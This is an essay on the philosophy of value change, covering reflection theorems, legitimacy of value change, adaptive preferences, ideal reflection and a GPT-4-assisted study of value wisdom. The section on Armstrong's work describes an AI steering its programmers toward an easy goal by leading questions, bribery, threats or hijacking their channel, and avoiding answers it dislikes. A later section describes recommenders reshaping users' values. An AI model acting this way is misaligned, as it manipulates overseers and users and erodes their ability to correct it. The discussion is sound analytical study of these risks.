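U₀(A) is Clara's present score for telling the truth, and u₁ and u₂ are the scores she will give the two finer options after reflection. q is the probability she will then assign to telling the truth in the first way, given that she tells the truth. E is the average over everything she thinks reflection might lead to. London and Mohseni call this the Refinement Reflection Principle. It implies that she can't expect reflection to make telling the truth look better or worse on the whole, because if she did, she should already have changed her score.

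Suppose Clara thinks she will score one of the finer options at 9 and the other at 3, but has no idea which will be which, and q is one half. The average is 6, as the principle requires. She expects a score of 6 if she acts without reflecting, but if she reflects first, she can choose whichever option turns out to score 9.

London and Mohseni's theorem generalises this. Suppose an agent's best option satisfies the principle, reflecting does not itself lower the agent's score, and the agent thinks the finer options may differ in value. Then the agent's expected score is strictly higher if it reflects before acting. The proof uses the fact that the larger of two different numbers is greater than any average that gives weight to both.

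The result closely resembles I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free information can't lower a rational agent's expected utility. A woman who looks at the sky before deciding whether to take an umbrella can't expect to do worse by looking, since she can ignore what she sees. In Good's theorem the benefit can be zero, as it is if she would take the umbrella in any weather. London and Mohseni rule out a zero benefit by assuming that the finer options may differ in value.

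Reflection takes time, and London and Mohseni also work out when an agent should stop if each round carries a fixed penalty and brings a smaller benefit than the last. The agent should continue as long as the next round's expected benefit is at least as large as the penalty. If three successive rounds would add 3, 1.5 and 0.5 points and the penalty is 1 point per round, Clara should reflect twice, for a net gain of 2.5 points. To follow this rule, she has to estimate the benefit of each round before she begins it.

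Splitting options can also end a conflict between values or between people. Clara may think that telling the truth is more honest and avoiding the subject is kinder, and not know how to weigh honesty against kindness. If talking the book through turns out to be both the most honest and the kindest thing she can do, she no longer needs to weigh them. London and Mohseni also describe an arborist and a baker who both want the same rare orange. The arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, but until they realise this, any gain for one seems to come at the other's expense. In the extreme case, where each cares about only one part, both get twice as much of what they want as they would from an even split.

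Probably no one's values changed in the case of the orange, since the arborist wanted seeds from the start and had overlooked a way to get them. Clara's case is less clear, but the calculation is the same whether she forms a new view about honesty or discovers one she already held. The theorem therefore can't show whether her refined value was latent.

The theorem also covers only some kinds of value change. London and Mohseni explicitly set aside transformative experiences and consider only agents who specify more precisely what they already care about. In Ammann's terms, the theorem covers value refinement but not value replacement, such as Anna's. It also doesn't cover value development, such as Bob's, unless his new concern for compassion was part of an old one.

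The reflection principle also excludes any change whose direction the agent can foresee. The librarian scores a life of gardening at 4 and knows that she would score it at 12 after taking the pill. She therefore violates the principle, and the theorem gives her no reason to take the pill. Garry violates it too if he scores an evening of poetry at 2 and expects to score it at 8 once he has learned to love poems. So the theorem doesn't contradict the goal-preservation argument, but it also doesn't support someone who sets out to acquire a new value.

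Some changes that nobody would call refinement do satisfy the principle. Clara's later self assigns the 9 that she gets by reflecting. A drug might make her later self adore one of the finer options and loathe the other, scoring them 100 and −88. These scores also average 6, so the drug satisfies the principle, and the theorem's calculation puts its benefit at 94. Excluding the drug requires a further condition, that her later scores express more accurately what she cares about now. London and Mohseni describe the changes they have in mind in roughly these terms, but the proof doesn't use this description. The problem could also arise without drugs. In Lee and Holyoak's experiments, the gap between people's ratings of two snacks grew while they were choosing between them. By the theorem's calculation, the higher rating for the chosen snack is a gain, whether or not anyone enjoyed the snack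 more.

### Steering one's own future values

Clara accepts whatever values her reflection leads her to. An agent that could influence the outcome might prefer instead to push its values in a convenient direction. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) examines this problem for machines that learn their values from people while already acting in the world.

Suppose a machine's programmers will eventually tell it to pursue one of two goals, R1 or R2, and it thinks these are equally likely. It could score 10 on R1, which is easy, but only 2 on R2, which is hard. If it leaves the programmers alone, its expected score is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. If it can get them to choose R1, it scores 10. Armstrong lists ways a machine might do this. It could choose whom to ask, ask when they are tired, or phrase its question to suggest the answer. In more extreme cases, it could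 bribe or threaten them, or take over the communication channel and send itself the answer. The machine needn't have favoured R1 to begin with. It steers towards R1 only because R1 is easier to satisfy.

One might hope to prevent this by having the machine judge the future by its present values, but then it may refuse to learn. Armstrong takes an example from a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard. A machine thinks it equally likely that the right goal is baking cakes and that it is causing deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask which goal is right before it acts. If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths and values them at half weight, which gives 1.5. How asking compares depends on how the machine judges the future and on what it expects to hear:

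| How the machine judges the future | Asking | Not asking |
|---|---|---|
| By its present, divided values | 1 | 1.5 |
| By the values it will then have, answer unknown | 2 | 1.5 |
| By the values it will then have, knowing the answer will be "cake" | 1 | 1.5 |

In the top row, the machine is again preserving its goal. It avoids asking because its later self would sometimes bake a single cake, which its present self values at only a half. In the middle row it asks, as its designers would want. In the bottom row it knows the answer in advance but avoids hearing it, because that would commit the machine to the harder goal. If cakes were easier to produce than deaths, it would seek the answer.

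The machine in the bottom row goes wrong because it knows what its values would be if it asked, but remains evenly divided as long as it doesn't. Armstrong therefore proposes a condition that he calls conservation of expected ethics. For every possible goal u and every action a,

expected probability that u is right, after a = present probability that u is right

Asking a question can satisfy this condition. If the answer is equally likely to be R1 or R2, the probability of R1 will go from one half to either 0 or 1, but its expected value remains one half. Making the programmers say R1 would raise that expected value to 1, which the condition forbids. The Refinement Reflection Principle is similar, and both are modelled on the rule that a rational agent can't expect new evidence to push its beliefs in a particular direction.

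Armstrong found that this condition doesn't remove every motive for avoiding an answer. Suppose the machine can make three of whichever thing is easy or one of whichever is hard, and will learn which is which before it acts. If it knows nothing about which goal is right, it will make three of the easy thing and expect to score 1.5. Suppose also that a reliable source, if asked, will say that the hard goal is right. The machine still thinks cake and death equally likely to be right, so the condition holds, but it would rather not ask, because asking lowers its expected score to 1. Armstrong therefore strengthens the condition so that it also holds given any particular fact, such as "cakes are easy". Once the machine learns that cakes are easy, it has to conclude that death is right whether it asked or not, so it gains nothing by not asking.

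Armstrong admitted that this stronger condition might be too restrictive, since nobody yet knew of a general kind of agent that met it. The condition also limits what can make a goal right. If R1 becomes right because the programmers say so, the machine can make R1 right by influencing what they say. The designers would have to define the right goal by something the machine can't affect, such as what the programmers would have said without its influence. The machine would then be discovering a value whose content was already definite, as believers in latent values think people do.

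In one sense, Armstrong's machine has fixed values even when it does steer. It scores each possible world by adding up the utilities that the candidate goals assign to that world, weighting each goal by the probability that it is the right one in that world. This rule never changes, and learning alters only the machine's estimate of which world it is in. So a fixed utility function can describe an agent whose goals develop, but the machine may still manipulate its teachers, depending on how the rule connects what they say with what is right.

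Applied to people, the condition would exclude much more than manipulation. The music student violates it if she enrols because she expects the class to make her love music, which is the usual reason for enrolling. She could satisfy it by taking the class to find out whether music is worth loving, with no expectation either way. A woman who chooses kind friends because she hopes to become like them is also steering her own values, whereas parents who send a child to a school that will make her kinder are steering the child's.

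Armstrong also describes an agent that doesn't need to satisfy the condition. It pursues one utility function until a certain event and another afterwards, and its incentives are balanced so that it gains nothing by blocking the change or bringing it about. This indifferent agent would let its designers change its values in the ways they had programmed it to accept. But because it gains nothing from the change, it has no reason to check that the new values are the ones they intended, or to repair the mechanism if it breaks.

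## What makes a change of values legitimate

Checking an agent's new values requires a standard. If the agent has fixed underlying values, they can in principle provide it. A change is learning when it serves those values better, and damage when it serves them worse. A developmental account gives up that standard. If Garry's love of poetry didn't follow from anything he valued before, he is in the same position as a cult member who has come to adore the leader, or an old man who has stopped caring about his friends. We need some other reason to welcome the first change and regret the other two. Neither Pettigrew's weighted average nor London and Mohseni's reflection principle provides one, since the first can favour joining the cult and a drug can satisfy the second.

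### Judging the process

In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, Ammann proposes judging a change of values by how it came about, not by the values it led to. She takes the word "legitimate" from political philosophy, where a government can be legitimate because it won a fair election, whatever people think of its laws.

Her examples are three people who come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a jazz concert but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening attentively until he loves the music. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley has no opinion of jazz until a video site starts recommending clips about it, and within a few weeks Finley is obsessed.

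All three end up with the same value, yet most people would approve of Daniel's change and object to Elsa's. Ammann thinks the difference lies in self-determination, meaning how far a person directs the process and can still slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel, an aspirant in Callard's sense, could have given up at any point. Elsa may have gone to the first meetings freely, but the cult's methods then undermined her control. Finley's case is mixed. Finley could have closed the site, but the firm chose the videos for profit, and such sites can exploit compulsive habits. Ammann calls the account provisional and allows that legitimacy may come in degrees.

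It is hard to say what counts as being able to stop. Suppose the cult never locks its doors. After a month Elsa could leave but doesn't want to, and after a month of listening Daniel doesn't want to stop either. Every successful change of values removes some of the wish to undo it, so Ammann has to add that the cult removed Elsa's wish in the wrong way, but we were meant to use the criterion to work out which ways are wrong. The two cases are easier to tell apart in the weeks before the change was complete. When Daniel got fed up, he could put on a different record. If the cult gave Elsa another dose of the drug when she had doubts, it was overriding her resistance, and we can say so without judging the value of jazz. But this comparison doesn't help with changes that happen too fast for anyone to have doubts.

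A commenter on the essay suggests a physical test, under which a change is illegitimate if something directly rearranges a person's brain, as heroin or an iron rod through the skull does. Antidepressants also act directly on the brain, and few people object to them. Exempting all drugs that people take voluntarily would allow too much, since it would cover a case the commenter imagines, in which a patient agrees to an antidepressant without knowing that it will make her psychotic. The exemption would therefore have to require informed consent. If Paul is right about transformative experience, nobody can give fully informed consent to becoming a parent, so a test that strictly required such consent would make the love of one's first child illegitimate.

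### Children and future selves

Children are also a problem for Ammann's criterion. A toddler doesn't choose her parents, can't leave them, and has few settled values to guide her own upbringing. On a strict reading, nearly everything her parents teach her is illegitimate, including the honesty and confidence that will later help her resist manipulation. Her parents can't avoid the problem by leaving her alone, since she would then pick up values from television and older children.

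Ammann plans to test the account on parenting and education, and expects to revise it. One natural revision is to ask whether an upbringing leaves the child able to direct her later changes. Parents who teach generosity would pass this test if they answer the child's questions about it, and fail if they punish her for asking. The test fits most people's judgments, but it no longer concerns only the process, because it favours adults who examine and revise their values. A community that prizes obedience would want a different kind of adult.

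An adult can also give up control on purpose. The smoker who wants to quit might ask a clinic to keep her for a month, whatever she says in the meantime. She directs the process by choosing it but can't stop it once it starts, so it meets one half of Ammann's criterion and fails the other. Another commenter compares such cases to crossing a hanging bridge on which it is dangerous to stop halfway. Crossing may be sensible even though the traveller can't turn back, and the commenter considers it acceptable if the traveller's ideal self would endorse it. Ammann takes the example seriously but is warier of the appeal to an ideal self, because a person may have several, and nobody knows what they would endorse.

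In one thought experiment, someone offers a woman a million dollars to take a pill that makes her one per cent more like a murderer. Each pill makes the next offer more tempting, so before taking the first she signs a contract never to take another. Her later self may want to break it. If people should be able to change course at every moment, the contract is unjust to her later self. But it can rightly bind her if the original choice is what matters, just as a vow made at twenty can then bind a monk at sixty.

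One way to compare these commitments is by how much control the person has over her life as a whole. The clinic takes away a month of choices but may free the smoker from a craving that would have interfered with her choices for decades. The monk's vow takes away forty years of choices and gives him no more control later. This comparison supports the clinic and counts against the vow, though a monk who values constancy above control would reject the measure.

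### Whether the new values should count

Ammann does not judge a change of values by the values it produces, because the change also alters the standard used to judge it. A librarian and the gardener she could have become would disagree about how good a life of gardening is, and Ammann sees no neutral standard for deciding which of them is right.

But a change of values can meet a process standard and still have terrible results. A man might cultivate cruelty as patiently as Daniel cultivated jazz, first suspecting it had some value, then practising it, and always free to stop. Ammann can reply that a legitimate change need not be a good one, just as a fairly elected parliament can pass a wicked law. That position is consistent, but we would then need a second standard to decide whether to stop him.

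A process standard can also rule out excellent results. Ammann would not press a button that instantly made everyone peaceful unless everyone affected could somehow back out. She accepts that her criterion rules out some good changes, but thinks that giving it up would risk much worse ones. She may well be right, but she is then defending a process standard by its outcomes.

Nor is self-determination neutral. The cult's leader could say that surrendering one's will is the highest good. Ammann offers three arguments that are meant to appeal to people whatever they value:

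- Following Immanuel Kant, a person who wants to be free to develop her own values should want the same freedom for everyone.
- Following John Rawls, people designing a society without knowing their place in it would protect this freedom.
- Following John Stuart Mill, people have often been wrong about what is valuable, so they should keep the ability to change their minds.

Kant's argument works only on someone who already wants the freedom. In Rawls's thought experiment, a designer who was certain that one way of life was best might prefer to guarantee that everyone lived it. Mill's argument is the most persuasive, but if our ancestors were wrong about slavery, then values can be wrong in some sense, and Ammann had hoped to do without any such sense. She could reply that our rejecting their values is enough, since it gives us reason to expect our descendants to reject some of ours. But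 a cult member also rejects her earlier values, and we don't take this as a sign that they were mistaken.

### The fox and the grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes tells himself that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes*, calls this an adaptive preference, and uses it to argue against utilitarians who want to satisfy people's desires. If desires adapt without limit, whatever we do will satisfy them, so the theory gives no guidance. And satisfying an adapted desire doesn't seem good enough, since the fox would have been better off with the grapes.

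Process standards have trouble with the fox because nobody manipulated him. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that, on Elster's account, the fox adapts unconsciously, in reaction to the pain of wanting what he can't have. One can therefore object that he didn't direct the change. Breakey's *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* attributes this objection to Elster, who held that such preferences are not autonomous, but adds that few writers would dismiss these preferences entirely.

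Lack of awareness can't be the whole problem. The office worker who came to prefer coffee also adapted to what was available without deciding to, but her new taste seems harmless. A man who is going deaf, by contrast, might train himself to stop missing music. He directs the whole change, yet, like the fox, he ends up no longer wanting something he can't have. Whether that is wisdom or a loss depends partly on whether a hearing aid would have worked.

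We could also test the fox's preference by lowering the vine. If he wants the grapes as soon as he can reach them, his preference was only following his circumstances. The office worker would pass this test, because she still chose coffee when tea was free and within reach. But suppose a country bars women from medicine, and a girl who wanted to be a doctor grows up thinking the work unpleasant. Thirty years later the law changes and she still isn't interested. She may simply have other interests by now, or the ban may have shaped her so thoroughly that lifting it makes no difference. The test can't distinguish these two cases, and the second is worse than what happened to the fox.

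An outcome standard handles her case more easily. It implies that, however content she is, she lost something if her life would have been better with medicine open to her. But the standard requires an account of what makes a life better, and if her own satisfaction doesn't settle that, the dispute between the librarian and the gardener arises again.

### Changing people and keeping them as they are

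Ammann developed her criterion because AI systems could change people's values illegitimately or prevent legitimate changes.

A system that recommends videos can improve its predictions by learning what Finley likes, or by changing Finley's tastes until they are easier to predict. Ammann expects firms with enough influence over their users to profit from the second method, and people's values to become simpler and more alike as a result. A commenter objects that most recommenders in use at the time picked whatever was most likely to get the next click. They might narrow people's tastes, but only as a side effect, and clickbait might make people less predictable. The danger grows when developers train a system to maximise engagement over months, because it then has an incentive to steer its users' values, as Armstrong's machine did. The commenter adds that good intentions wouldn't solve this,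 since designers would still have to specify which changes were legitimate. Ammann agrees with most of these points.

The commenter also proposes judging what the system does by the values the person would have had without it. This standard would stop a system from turning Finley into someone whom Finley, left alone, would have despised. But the commenter admits that it could also stop a system from doing what a good teacher does, because a student who never met the teacher wouldn't have valued the result.

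The second risk, value collapse, can arise without manipulation. Ammann adapts the idea and takes the term from the philosopher Nguyen. When people put a number on something they care about, they focus on what the number measures. They stop noticing what it leaves out, so they have no occasion to correct it. A student who watches her grade average may gradually forget about curiosity. A manager who reads job applications himself may come across an unusual candidate and realise that the firm needs something he hadn't thought of. If a system scores the applications by last year's criteria, he never sees that candidate. Similarly, an assistant that chooses hobbies for a man named George by his present tastes will tend to leave him with those tastes.

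Reducing one risk can increase the other. An assistant that never influenced George would never introduce him to anything new. Ammann's criterion suggests letting George decide how adventurous the suggestions are and change his mind later. That would help, although George has to decide using his current tastes.

Researchers who study real conversations need a test they can apply to a transcript. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how chatbot use can disempower people, distinguishes users who refined their own values from users who, because of the chatbot, took on moral positions that felt foreign to them. Its instructions for marking a conversation require explicit evidence that the chatbot was the cause. Signs of distortion include later feeling "talked into" a position or resenting having deferred to the chatbot. Regretting an action isn't enough. These rules should reduce false alarms,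 but they can detect only influence that the user came to reject, so they would miss Elsa, who is delighted with her love of jazz.

### What one would value after ideal reflection

If neither the old values nor the new ones can serve as the standard, perhaps the values a person would hold after reflecting under ideal conditions, with all the facts and unlimited time, can. A change would then be learning if it brought her closer to those values. Many philosophers go further and hold that something is valuable for a person because an idealised version of her would value it. This view explains some ordinary mistakes about what to value. A man devoted to his puppy's happiness would stop caring about it if he knew the puppy was an unconscious robot. A woman might drop a political cause once she realised she had joined it to impress a friend.

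The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has long been drawn to this view, but he doubts that it can supply an authoritative standard. One of his objections is indeterminacy. If people had a utility function in their heads, we could imagine giving them more information without changing the function. But people have a tangle of conflicting attitudes, which reflection is supposed to turn into values, so we can't identify the right kind of reflection as the kind that keeps their values the same.

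Full information would also take a mind far larger than a human's. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who begs him to fill the world with intricate patterns of light instead of happy puppies, for reasons he can't understand. Perhaps this being sees something precious that Carlsmith can't, or perhaps it has lost its way, and on this view no independent truth about value settles which. Smaller cases raise the same doubt. Suppose a novel that contains no falsehoods reliably turns altruists into egoists. An altruist has to decide whether ideal reflection includes reading the novel, but if she reads it, she will come to think that it does.

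His second objection is that attempts to say which reflection is ideal become circular. If we judge by a person's present attitudes, those attitudes may conflict with each other, and we can't use reflection to criticise them, as we meant to. If we judge by her idealised attitudes, we first have to know how to idealise her. Requiring only that a person approve of the procedure after going through it would not rule out brainwashing, since a competent brainwasher can produce that approval.

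Carlsmith's third objection is that treating an ideal self as the authority makes a person passive. She is always trying to find out what that self would choose. If she reached the ideal state and asked what to do, the answer would be whatever she would do in that state, so she would still have to choose. Carlsmith concludes that people must partly create their values, and that they may reject an ideal self they find repellent.

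Indeterminacy is the most serious of the three problems with using ideal reflection to test legitimacy. A woman can accept that the final choice is hers and still want to know what reflection would lead her to value, but if there is no single answer, she can't judge a change by whether it brings her closer to it. Carlsmith allows that different procedures might converge, and that they would agree on some things even if they didn't fully converge. For example, none of the selves he could plausibly become would devote itself to eating bricks. So the test might rule out a drug that gave him that ambition, but leave open whether he should become an egoist.

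### The same rule in a different order

Convergence can fail even for someone who follows a sensible rule and makes no mistakes. Suppose Clara judges each new case the same way as the most similar case she has already judged, with cases placed on a scale from 0 to 10. She starts with the verdicts that telling a plain lie (at 0) is dishonest and that keeping quiet when nobody has asked (at 10) is honest. She then meets two new cases, misleading someone with a carefully chosen truth (at 4) and changing the subject to avoid a question (at 6).

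| | If she meets the misleading truth first | If she meets the change of subject first |
|---|---|---|
| First new verdict | Misleading truth: 4 from the lie, 6 from silence, so dishonest | Change of subject: 4 from silence, 6 from the lie, so honest |
| Second new verdict | Change of subject: 2 from the misleading truth, 4 from silence, so dishonest | Misleading truth: 2 from the change of subject, 4 from the lie, so honest |

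Clara ends up strict if she considers the cases in the first order and lax if she considers them in the second. The strict Clara and the lax one will disagree about every later case between 2 and 8, even though they have considered exactly the same cases. Both sets of verdicts are stable, because when she reconsiders either new case in light of all the others, the nearest is always the other new case, which confirms her verdict.

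She could remove the effect of order by comparing every case only with her two original verdicts. She would then always judge the misleading truth dishonest and the change of subject honest. But none of her new judgments would influence later ones, so she would apply her childhood values for life.

The example also raises a difficulty for Ammann's criterion. A teacher who wanted Clara to be lax would only have to present the change of subject first. Clara would hear no lies, feel no pressure and be free to stop at any time. She would have had no more control over the result if chance had set the same order, even though we may think of the teacher as steering her. Unlike chance, the teacher has a purpose, which may not be Clara's, and might be ready to try something else if she resists.

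### Asking whether someone became wiser

People often agree that a particular change was a gain without agreeing on any general standard. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tried to collect such judgments and use them to guide AI systems. They drew on the philosopher Charles Taylor, who thought a move from one value to another can be an advance without reference to any ultimate principle. By their definition, a person considers value A wiser than value B in some situation if, once she has learned to choose by A, she no longer needs B there. She might no longer need B because A clarifies what was important about B or balances B with other things that matter.

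They recruited 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Each chose one of three questions that someone might put to a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl asks what to do about a possible abortion. In another, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework, and the third asks what weapons the rioters of January 6th used. The study then had three stages:

1. A chatbot built on GPT-4 interviewed each participant about how to answer the question. It tried to get past slogans by asking what the participant had paid attention to in choices of their own, and it summarised the resulting value on a card.
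2. GPT-4 wrote stories in which a fictional person moved from one participant's value to another's. Each participant read three and said whether the person had become wiser, with "not sure" as an option.
3. Where a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second.

The median participant took 15 minutes. The resulting network had 85 values, 100 arrows and only one small cycle. In the homework case, participants thought that someone who moved from instilling discipline to igniting curiosity had become wiser, because both are meant to create a sense of achievement and igniting curiosity does so better. They saw no such gain in moving from igniting curiosity to fostering a healthy family, which only shifts attention to something else.

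Following chains of arrows also changed which values ranked highest. "Informed Autonomy", the value most often expressed by women who had had or considered an abortion, rose in the ranking as more people took part, but slipped slightly when votes were simply counted. The researchers take this as a sign that the method can find relevant experience without anyone deciding in advance who the experts are.

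After the process, 89.1% of participants felt well represented, and 70.3% said they had learned something about other people's values. Klingefjord and colleagues also report a figure of 89% for the fairness of the network, but they describe it in two ways. In their main account, participants saw their own value beside one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise, and 89% agreed that theirs was in a fair position. In an appendix, they say that 89% of people with a "less wise" value endorsed the wiser one ahead of their own. The second claim is much stronger, because people can think their value's position is fair and still disagree that the other value is wiser.

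It is also unclear how much of the agreement was about the values. GPT-4 wrote each story to make the change look like a gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. They could test this by showing some participants a story in which the same change is reversed. If majorities approved of moving from discipline to curiosity and also of the reverse, participants would be judging GPT-4's writing more than the values. The near absence of circles is some evidence against this, but it is weaker evidence if GPT-4 rarely wrote stories in both directions.

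If the agreement survived that check, it would show that Americans who disagree about abortion share some views about what counts as growing wiser, which could help them settle what a chatbot should say. It wouldn't show that the changes they favour are improvements by any other standard. Five hundred people from another century might have agreed just as firmly that a girl who moved from curiosity to obedience had become wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues also leave open how the method would work in countries such as Nigeria or China.

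The participants are in one way better judges than Elsa, because they haven't undergone the change they are judging. Elsa would say that the cult made her wiser, but so would everyone else it had converted, so their agreement adds no evidence. It would be better evidence if people who had never joined read an accurate account of her year there, including the drugs, and still thought she had gained.
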